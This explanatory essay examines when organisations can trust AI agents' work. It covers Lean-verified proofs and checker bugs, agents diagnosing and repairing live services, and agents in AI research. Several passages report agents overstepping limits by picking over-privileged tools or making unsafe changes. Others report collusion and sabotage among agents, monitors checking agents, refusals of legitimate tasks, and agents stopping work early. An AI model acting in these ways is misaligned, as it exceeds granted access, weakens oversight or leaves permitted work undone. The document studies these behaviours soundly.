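An organisation can safely accept a mathematical proof from a stranger if the stranger writes it in a form that a computer can check, even if the proof is a file of many gigabytes that nobody can read. The author's trustworthiness matters less for this than for any other work an outside agent can do.

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, one of the best known, the author states a theorem and writes a proof, which Lean turns into a long series of small logical steps. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (basic assumptions that need no proof), and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for AI language models, because a model that writes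 nonsense just has to try again. The reader has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem, but not the author.

### Which lines a person has to read

Lean's home page gives a short example, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

theorem exists_prime_factor : ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n := by
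```

The first line defines a prime as a number n greater than 1 that no number between 1 and n divides. The theorem states that for every n greater than 1, some prime k divides n. The proof follows the word "by". A reviewer must read these two lines but can skip the proof, however long it is.

If the author forgets the condition "1 < n" in the definition, the number 1 counts as prime, because no numbers between 1 and 1 could divide it. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem becomes trivially true, and the kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of a worthless result.

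Other mistakes make a theorem impossible to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An author who made this mistake would probably notice it after failing to find a proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing appears wrong.

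Some statements take far longer to read than these. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. So the time people need to review a machine-checked proof depends on the length of its definitions, not the length of the proof.

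### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to read it once.

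The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. This was quick partly because insiders had written the specification long before. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, vet what goes into it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that gave the library a formal statement of the hypothesis. The hypothesis is that wherever the zeta function, which encodes information about the primes, equals zero, except at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½.

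Even this statement was later corrected. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first formal version did not exclude 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did not affect whether the statement was true, and the current version excludes 1 anyway.

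Computers did nearly all the remaining work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted most of these results on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors |
| List the axioms the proof uses | A hidden assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
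| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's version | A subtly different statement | A match |
| Recheck the proof with nanoda, a separately written checker | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Recheck it with con-leche, another checker | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

Dozens of other people also compiled the code, and all produced the same exported proof file. Huawei and its British reviewers had needed years to get matching results from the same Huawei source code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which he compiled everything, listed the axioms, replayed every file through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda. By 21 November all four steps had finished without an error.

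The checkers took precautions because compiling Lean code can run other commands on the computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends compiling them in a sandbox, exporting the logical steps as plain data and checking that data outside the sandbox, where the author's code cannot interfere. An insider also writes the theorem in a separate file, and a tool called comparator checks that the outsider has proved exactly that theorem, so the proof can be accepted automatically.

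Compiling can take a lot of resources, mostly computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

On 25 November a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, which all accepted it after five hours. The wording of the theorems had not changed, so people had almost nothing new to read. Ordinary software needs a fresh review after a rewrite, as Huawei's faulty repair showed.

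A proof in prose takes much longer to check than one a computer can verify. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Readers have to judge every step of a prose proof themselves, so the author's reputation affects whether they make the effort.

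Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and the Lean code does little to explain it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 claims it does not prove. In the cost formula, the checks brought p close to 1 with very little insider time, but people will need far longer to get the full value, v, from the result.

### Bugs in the checkers

The kernel can contain mistakes too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report, and nanoda's bug already had a fix.

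In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) uses the episode to question whether independent checkers are worth the effort. He knows of no case where one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. But extra checkers still make cheating harder, since a false proof has to pass all of them, and running them takes little effort when the alternative is trusting a single program.

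The threat of AI agents exploiting bugs in Lean is so far mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the creator of con-leche says he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He built con-leche as a stronger defence, with a proof that its code never accepts a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this guarantee assumes standard set theory is consistent and does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean also ships con-ron, a version written in another programming language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

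Con-leche and con-ron are examples of proved programs with incomplete specifications. Sutherland found that the versions that came with Lean in November could not process the Riemann proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support. The programs had been proved without error, but their specification required them only to reject every false proof, not to accept every valid one, so a program that rejected everything would have satisfied it. The gap did little harm here, since both programs stopped without a verdict and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. It would matter much more in a payment system, where a program that refused every payment could meet a similar specification.

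### Security proofs for 123 libraries

The same method works for software, because the instructions in a program have precise meanings. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

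The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random or malformed data to see whether it crashes. Such a test can try billions of inputs but never all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer expects always to be true). The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a design much less common in ordinary computers than x64 or ARM.

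The proofs do not establish that the libraries give correct answers. An image library could turn every picture upside down and still meet this specification. The proofs also do not cover functions that the tests never call, or copies of the libraries compiled for other processors.

Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Maintainers would still need to review the fixes, because a change could stop a crash by deleting a useful feature, and the proof would not rule that out.

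Earlier projects of this kind took experts years. The best known is seL4, a small operating-system core. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years, for 200,000 lines of proof about 8,700 lines of C code. Claude wrote 900 times as many lines, but that ratio exaggerates the progress. The seL4 team proved that its code does everything a detailed specification requires, a much stronger result than proving that code doesn't crash. AI-written proofs can also be far longer than necessary, as the Riemann proof was before its rewrite. Still, even with the weaker goal, verifying 123 libraries would have been an implausibly large project for human experts.

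The project also needed little new work on specifications, because developers had already chosen which functions to test and software converted their fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude separately proved that the Linux code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard, which people had also written years earlier. A company that wanted proofs about its own unusual software would have to write the requirements itself.

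### Checking the result and checking the specification

A proof checker can only confirm that work meets its formal specification. An insider still has to decide what is worth proving and check that the formal statement expresses it.

The double-charge bug in the payments example shows how this can fail. Suppose the company asks an agent to prove that its program never charges a customer twice for one purchase. Someone must define "one purchase" precisely, and an engineer might reasonably choose "all requests with the same reference number". But the faulty program gave every repeated request a new number, so it would meet this specification and still charge customers twice. A correct definition has to group requests for the same purchase even when their reference numbers differ, and the proof also needs an accurate assumption about how the bank treats repeated requests.

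People can also mistake a proof of one statement for a proof of another. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard's Xena post reports that for around 38 of those 290, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code might assume so. For one paper on a 1960 conjecture in algebra, the code proved a lesser result from later in the text.

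An organisation can reduce this risk by writing the formal statement itself before an agent starts, as Mathlib's contributors did for the Riemann hypothesis. It can also ask the agent to prove a few simple facts that should follow from the statement. For example, an agent using the faulty definition of a prime would fail to prove that 1 is not prime, and the reviewer would know to recheck the definition.

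### Counterexamples and crashing inputs

Some results are easy to check without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns sets of polynomials with as many polynomials as variables. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a set stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can always turn the outputs back into the inputs.

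In 2026, an AI model found a counterexample, one of the results behind Paulson's remark that language models are now quite good at finding them. A reader can check it with ordinary algebra software by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so the input cannot be recovered from the output. The search was hard because there are infinitely many sets of polynomials to try, but the reader does not need to know how the model searched.

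Anyone can similarly check whether an input crashes a program by running the program on it. But reproducing a flaw may not show whether it is dangerous. The curl maintainers could reproduce the flaws that Anthropic's scan reported, but they still had to work out which ones endangered users.

### Why most work has no such check

Most work, including some of the world's most widely used software, has no specification precise enough for a computer to check it against. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that the Python language has no precise written definition, so in practice Python is whatever its main program, CPython, does. Their agents copied parts of CPython into Lean. Before trying to prove anything, they tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, to avoid proving facts about an inaccurate copy. The work produced 418 bug reports,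 including about 55 for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Its 613,318 lines of Lean covered 16% of CPython.

Ordinary applications are even harder to specify completely. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes a standard demonstration website that a developer wrote entirely in Lean. He proved a few of its properties, but most of the work was the same engineering as in any other language. He relied on the site's official tests to show that it worked. Tests are weaker than a proof because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

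Tests and proofs also cannot settle some choices in software design. Andrew Lamb did not want the DataFusion patches because they solved a problem nobody had, and a proof that they were correct would not have changed that.

Office work rarely has a formal specification. Even detailed checklists proved unreliable for judging the Remote Labor Index's projects, and two managers may disagree about what a report should achieve.

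Even when a computer can't check a whole task, it can sometimes check parts of it exactly. A program can confirm that a hospital's budget adds up or that its rota never puts one nurse on two wards at once, no matter who prepared them. Someone still has to judge whether the budget is sensible and whether the nurses will accept the rota.

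## Diagnosing and repairing live services

When an online service fails, engineers have to find the cause and repair it while customers wait. They can't write a full specification first, because nobody yet knows what is wrong, and the repair changes a system that people are using. Live services are therefore one of the strongest cases for giving an agent insider access, but most stages of the work only require reading.

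### One outage from alert to recovery

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of demonstration online shops with simulated customers and introduced about sixty faults over an hour. In one run, a fault gave the checkout service the wrong image tag, the label that specifies which packaged version of a program to run. An agent called Keep-agent dealt with it while four other faults were active.

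| Stage | What happened | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minute 62: the fault began and set off alerts | Read alerts |
| Diagnosis | The agent grouped the related alerts and found the wrong tag | Read logs, measurements and recent changes |
| Choice of remedy | It decided to return the service to its previous version | Know the possible remedies and what each would affect |
| Repair | Minute 65: it rolled the service back | Change the live service |
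| Confirmation | By minute 70 the service was healthy, and it stayed healthy | Read new measurements |

The rollback was the only step that changed anything. An agent unable to perform it could have recommended it to an engineer, who could have carried it out. Confirming that the repair worked requires new data, though, because logs copied beforehand can't show the result.

In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code could make changes but still did not repair the service in time. It found the affected service, but tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected before reaching the right remedy, a rollback, at minute 52. The benchmark itself removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

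### Diagnosis from a copy of the records

*TSG Suggester* (2026) cites research on cloud outages which found that diagnosis usually takes longer than the fix. An agent with read-only access could therefore still help with the slower part of the work.

OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well agents diagnose 335 recorded failures. The agent gets a copy of about 2 gigabytes of logs, measurements and request records from a 30-minute window. It has to identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began, or some combination of these. An answer gets full marks only if every requested part is right, with the time correct to within a minute (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). Engineers in a real outage can often act on a less complete or less precise answer.

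The best earlier results they cite come from RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows.

| OpenRCA dataset | Fully correct with RCAFlow's knowledge base | Fully correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 40.4% | 12.5% |
| Market | 34.5% | 10.1% |
| Telecom | 47.1% | 15.7% |

The agent had the same records in both columns, so most of the difference came from written knowledge about how to read them. Gopal and Krishnan found something similar. They had a model work out rules from past failures in one deployment of the Market system, such as which measurements distinguish one fault from another, then gave the rules to an agent diagnosing failures in a second deployment. The agent solved 28 of 78 cases with these rules, 19 with rules that people had written with an AI assistant's help, and 11 with no rules. The method needs past failures whose causes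 are already known, which a large operator would have but a new service would not.

ITBench, also from 2025, gives agents a running system to repair in 42 outage scenarios, and an agent succeeds when the alert clears. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) lists a newer version, ITBench-AA, in which agents must identify the causes of 59 faults from recorded evidence. Leading models scored below 50% on it when it came out in 2026. Agents have done better on other tests. On Cloud-OpsBench, which replays saved snapshots of a system, root-cause accuracy reached 76%, but the score for whether the evidence supported the diagnosis was 38%. On SREGym, where agents face one fault at a time in a live system, the best results are 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. The faults and scoring differ too much between these tests for the results to show what live access adds.

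Real incidents can be easier to diagnose than OpenRCA's, because the alert already narrows the search. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes a diagnostic agent that processed 10,492 incidents at Lenovo over 53 days. It was right on 97% of one group of incidents, taking about 30 seconds each. On the harder remainder, where several components interacted or evidence was missing, it was right on 54%, even with up to three rounds of further analysis.

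An agent may not need the raw records. In *EviRCA* (2026), ordinary software extracts a compact set of evidence, and a language model makes the diagnosis from that alone. An organisation could run the extraction on its own machines and keep customers' data out of what it sends an outside agent. But the agent can't find the cause if the extraction left out the relevant evidence. If it then has to ask a person for each missing log, it gets feedback as slowly as a researcher waiting for results from private health records.

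### Agents that read live systems and advise

Some large operators avoid that delay by letting agents read live systems with roughly an employee's level of access. Like outsiders, the agents still can't change those systems.

Meta's Diviner hides tools known to change systems from its agent, and engineers decide whether and how to act on the agent's findings (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Meta has used Diviner in several thousand incidents. Among incidents with a reviewed answer, it found the exact cause in 45% and gave a useful direction in 60%. It typically finishes in about 15 minutes, and in a recent set of about 100 incidents it had a first useful hypothesis after seven minutes.

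Incidents in which Meta's teams used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, when engineers have stopped the harm to users. Engineers also spent about 15% less effort before that point. These comparisons are observational, so differences in staffing or in the incidents may explain part of the gap. The reduction was only 0–10% for groups of incidents that had no custom instructions for the agent. Insiders at Meta therefore spend time writing and maintaining instructions, even though they don't have to specify each incident.

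Better access to evidence would help Diviner more than the power to make changes. It found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure and network incidents but only 25% of those involving experiments on users. Diagnosing the second kind requires records of which users got which version of a feature and when, and Ghosh and colleagues say these must be in a form the agent can read. They also found that agents can mistake a failed query for evidence that nothing is wrong. Diviner labels each result as data, a valid empty answer or a failure, and does not count failures for or against any explanation.

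Google has stronger evidence of cause and effect, though for a smaller reduction. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. Google measured this with A/B testing, comparing incidents with and without the tool. It also credits AI-generated dashboards with cutting mitigation time by about 44% in the incidents they support. The dashboards let engineers launch some remedies directly, so part of that gain may come from faster repairs.

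*Bian Que* (2026) reports that repair time fell by more than half over six months in production, and that its system produced a diagnosis within five minutes for 95% of the alerts that deserved attention. About 80% of the diagnoses were correct, and most errors came from missing knowledge about newly deployed services. The system also blocked unstable releases before they caused alerts, so better diagnosis may not account for the whole improvement.

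Bad advice also takes up insiders' time. When a diagnosis agent fails at Microsoft, engineers often read its steps, adjust its instructions and run it again by hand, according to *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026).

It is harder to find out how often engineers follow an agent's advice. At Meta, the people responsible for each service accepted 90% of the proposed updates to Diviner's instructions that passed automated checks and reached them, but that figure doesn't cover the remedies engineers chose during outages.

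Google has since gone beyond advice with AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents on its own but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. Even for minor incidents, it submits each proposed action to a separate control system, which can approve the action in place of a person. The control system does a trial run without changing anything, checks that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions already under way. If the risk looks high, it refers the decision to an engineer. Engineers can also pause every agent at once.

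### What happens when agents make the repair

Fu and colleagues tested agents that could read everything they needed but had only narrow rights to make repairs. Their benchmark has 20 outages in three business applications, and ten models made 3,000 attempts. To pass, a repair had to restore the service under continuing traffic, survive a restart or a repeat of the outage's trigger, and leave protected data and settings intact. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

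The agents quickly took a correct first step, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts they made every change in the reference solution, yet 672 of those attempts still failed. In about half of the 672, the service had not properly recovered, often because a backlog or damaged records remained. In nearly all the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, typically by undoing its own fix or making a further, unsafe change. An engineer who applied the correct change and refused the later ones would have prevented some of these failures.

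Choosing a remedy seems to be a weak point even when the diagnosis is right. Fu and colleagues cite one study in which 40–62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action. In another, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Agents can also make an outage worse. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow customer requests in their demonstration shops with the number when nobody intervened. One agent, which used the model Kimi K2.5 to draw up a single diagnosis and repair plan at each turn, increased these requests by 50% on average across three shops and repaired none of the faults. If the faults alone would have cost a company $10,000, and the cost rose in proportion to failed or slow requests, the agent would have added $5,000 to L, the expected harm in the cost formula.

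Seven of the 19 configurations Tian and colleagues tested, including a simple rule-based program without AI, left customers worse off than no intervention. The best configuration reduced bad requests by 23%. Small differences mean little, because one agent that apparently made no changes still did 1–7% better than no intervention.

Across all configurations, agents located up to 49% of the faults but repaired at most 2.4%. The test was unusually hard: about six faults were active at once, most lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the agent had less than two minutes for each turn. The models were also relatively cheap. The low repair rate is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest agents could do in an ordinary outage. However, the increase in bad requests is an example of harm that an agent without write access could not have caused directly.

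### Agents use more power than they need

Agents often choose a powerful tool when a limited one would do, so an organisation that judged the access they need by the tools they use would overestimate it.

ToolPrivBench, which Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measures this in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three limited tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. In one task, the agent must change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the database. The first attempt with a limited tool fails with a temporary error, such as system maintenance.

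Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the limited ones. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks. It chose the powerful tool first in only five of them, and in the rest it switched after one or two limited tools had failed. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of this behavior, and temporary errors are common during outages, so agents may be especially likely to overreach when repairing live services.

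Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test with eight models. They counted any use of a powerful tool, even after all three limited tools had failed once, because retrying a limited tool always worked. They also tried labelling each tool with its level of power and telling the agent to prefer the least powerful one. The table shows results for five of the models.

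| Model | Used a powerful tool | Same, with labels and instruction | Finished without one | Same, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B was half as likely to use one too early, but it usually used one after trying each limited tool once. The instruction helped more because it told agents to retry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

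The test is designed to make overreach more likely. Without the temporary errors, two smaller Qwen models used powerful tools in only 6–8% of tasks. But newer models overreach in other settings too. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 requests about email, shopping and files. For 51.2% of them, the model chose a set of instructions with broader powers than necessary, though the prompt did not tell it to prefer narrower ones.

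Taking permissions away, as researchers did with coding agents' test runs, is a better way to find out what access an agent needs. Every task in ToolPrivBench would still have been possible if Kimi K2.5 had lost all the powerful tools.

### What waiting for approval costs

An agent with only an outsider's power to act can detect an outage, diagnose it, recommend a remedy and confirm recovery, as long as it gets fresh data. Someone else has to make the repair. The checkout outage lasted about eight minutes from fault to recovery. If an engineer had needed five minutes to read the agent's recommendation and approve the rollback, it would have lasted about 13 minutes.

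Those minutes cost far more than the engineer's time. At $100 an hour, five minutes of an engineer's work costs about $8. If an outage loses a company $1,000 a minute, the same five minutes cost $5,000. The $1,000 figure is invented, and actual losses vary enormously between services.

Approval can also shorten outages by stopping bad repairs. Suppose it adds d minutes to every outage. Suppose also that a share q of the agent's proposed repairs are harmful ones that the engineer would stop, and each would have prolonged the outage by m minutes. Approval reduces the average length of an outage if:

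q·m > d

If approval takes five minutes and each bad repair adds an hour of outage, approval is worthwhile when the engineer stops a harmful repair in more than about 8% of reviews. The loss per minute does not affect this threshold, because the delay and the added outage are both measured in minutes. It does matter if a bad repair also causes lasting damage, such as lost data. If that damage costs $120,000 and the outage costs $1,000 a minute, each bad repair is equivalent to 180 minutes of outage, including the added hour, and the threshold falls to about 3%.

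This helps explain why Google requires approval for critical operations even though delay is especially harmful there. A mistake in a critical system can spread widely, so m is large. For a minor incident with a familiar fix, q and m may both be small enough that waiting for an engineer does more harm than good.

An organisation can also shorten the delay. Meta now starts Diviner on early warning signs, before they are serious enough to alert an engineer, so its findings are typically available about half an hour sooner. Google's engineers try to stop the harm to users before they look for the underlying cause. In the simulated outage in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026), the agent first matches the symptoms to a standard remedy. Google Cloud's version of the article lists remedies such as redirecting traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding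 capacity. Engineers can approve a choice from a short list faster than a repair that an agent has just invented, and they can decide in advance which choices need no approval.

Rollbacks are becoming riskier, which weakens the case for approving them in advance. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when agents submit dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to an older version may also remove important bug fixes and security patches. They recommend building new features with switches that can turn off just the faulty part. An organisation could let an agent operate those switches without letting it replace the whole program.

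## AI research with and without a laboratory's systems

Companies that build AI models use agents in their own research. In 2025 Shlegeris wrote in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* that security staff at these companies often seemed to picture such agents as outsiders, working through small, locked-down systems. He guessed that the agents would need an employee's wide access to do their jobs, and that fixed automatic limits could not make such access safe. He was not sure he was right, and thought it was very important to find out.

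### Replies to the prediction

One reader replied that wherever an agent lacks an employee's permissions, a person has to step in and becomes the bottleneck. The reader described giving different agents different permissions as a possible way around this. One agent could read part of the codebase, test changes in a sandbox and open pull requests. Others could review those requests, and still others could guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. But the reader expected companies to prefer a single agent that does everything, because it would probably work better and cost less.

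Another reader said that human programmers would also work faster with full control of live systems, yet most software companies don't give it to them. Companies may have even more reason to divide roles among agents. If one of 100 programmers keeps breaking things, the company can fire that person, but a fault in one copy of a model is present in all 100 copies. Shared faults also weaken the case for having agents check each other. A third reader suggested that copies of a model could collude more easily than people with separate minds, such as an accountant and an electrician trying to agree on a plan to rob their client.

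One commenter guessed, without giving data, that a company could probably get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. It is unclear what 20% of access would mean, since reading a manual and deleting a database each require one permission. The commenter also wanted the agent to report when more access would help, so that a person could decide whether to grant it. That would work only if agents notice what they are missing, and the agents searching the simulated company's records did not do so on the hardest questions.

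### What each stage of research needs

Breaking research into stages makes the disagreement easier to test. Some stages need company secrets, some need expensive computers, and a few need model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model.

| Stage | Secrets | Computing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an experiment | Unpublished results, to avoid repeating failures | Little | No |
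| Writing the code | The company's training code, if the experiment builds on it | A small machine for tests | No |
| Running it | The code and data in the run | Often a large cluster | If the run starts from the company's own model |
| Reading the results | The results themselves | Little | Only to study the model's internal workings |
| Deciding what to do next | Results, priorities and budgets | Little | No |

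The agent that writes the code doesn't need the power to copy weights or control the cluster. The company can run submitted code on its own machines and return the measurements, as OpenSAFELY does with health records.

Secrets are harder to do without, because they matter at every stage of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of their value. Anthropic let METR examine internal data, but cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. It described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An agent without that information would probably propose worse experiments, just as a rival company would.

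An AI company that uses its own model can show it secrets without sending them to a supplier. If the agent's sandbox also has no internet connection, the agent has few ways to leak them. The company can therefore expand the agent's read access much further than its permission to change shared systems.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It divides the work between two agents to keep coding skill out of the measurement. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back.

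| | Researcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, training data and validation data | Yes | Yes |
| The experiment's code | No | Writes it |
| The H100, a chip for training AI models | Only through the Coder | Yes |
| Measurements during a run | Live | Yes |
| Score on the validation data | Yes | Yes |
| Final test data and score | No | Yes |
| Internet | Yes | Yes |

An AI monitor rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that would reveal the test data. Another monitor checks each report for test scores and for research advice from the Coder. The Researcher can also ask a separate AI model about the Coder's progress, and typically gets an answer in 15 seconds.

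The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch so that no solutions would be online. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and five days in total. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They directed the same Coder under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard.

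The main measure is how much computing the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by how much the model needs:

Compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If an expert finished after 40 hours and a model first matched the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier would be 2. If the model's final score is lower, the comparison uses that score instead. The newest models often beat the experts' final scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared these models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the results to the experts' scale.

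Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for all models barely changed the figure. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

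The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. An insider may therefore have to ask for repeat runs before relying on an agent's promising result, which adds to review time.

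### Separating the choice from the code

The division between Researcher and Coder seems to have done little harm. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, writing and running code directly on the H100. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a Coder. The uncertainty is large, and the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 30% from the division to a gain of about 67%. The comparison also slightly favoured the single agent, which used a higher reasoning setting than the Coder. Dividing the work cost more, at $190 per run instead of $101, because several models had to exchange messages.

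This supports the reader's suggestion to give agents different permissions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also supports it, reporting that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments also produced collusion and sabotage, so a company cannot assume that a second agent is an independent check on the first.

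Dividing the work does not remove the need for access. TasteVal's Coder could run any command on its machine, and a company that copied this setup would still have to decide how much to trust the agent in that role. The risk was small in TasteVal because the machine had one H100 and no company secrets.

The Researcher also depended on seeing results. In a variant of four tasks, it no longer saw the validation data, the scores or the scoring method, though it still got the Coder's reports. Both models' efficiency multipliers fell by more than half, Opus 5.0's from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models usually tried to make up for the missing scores by building their own tests.

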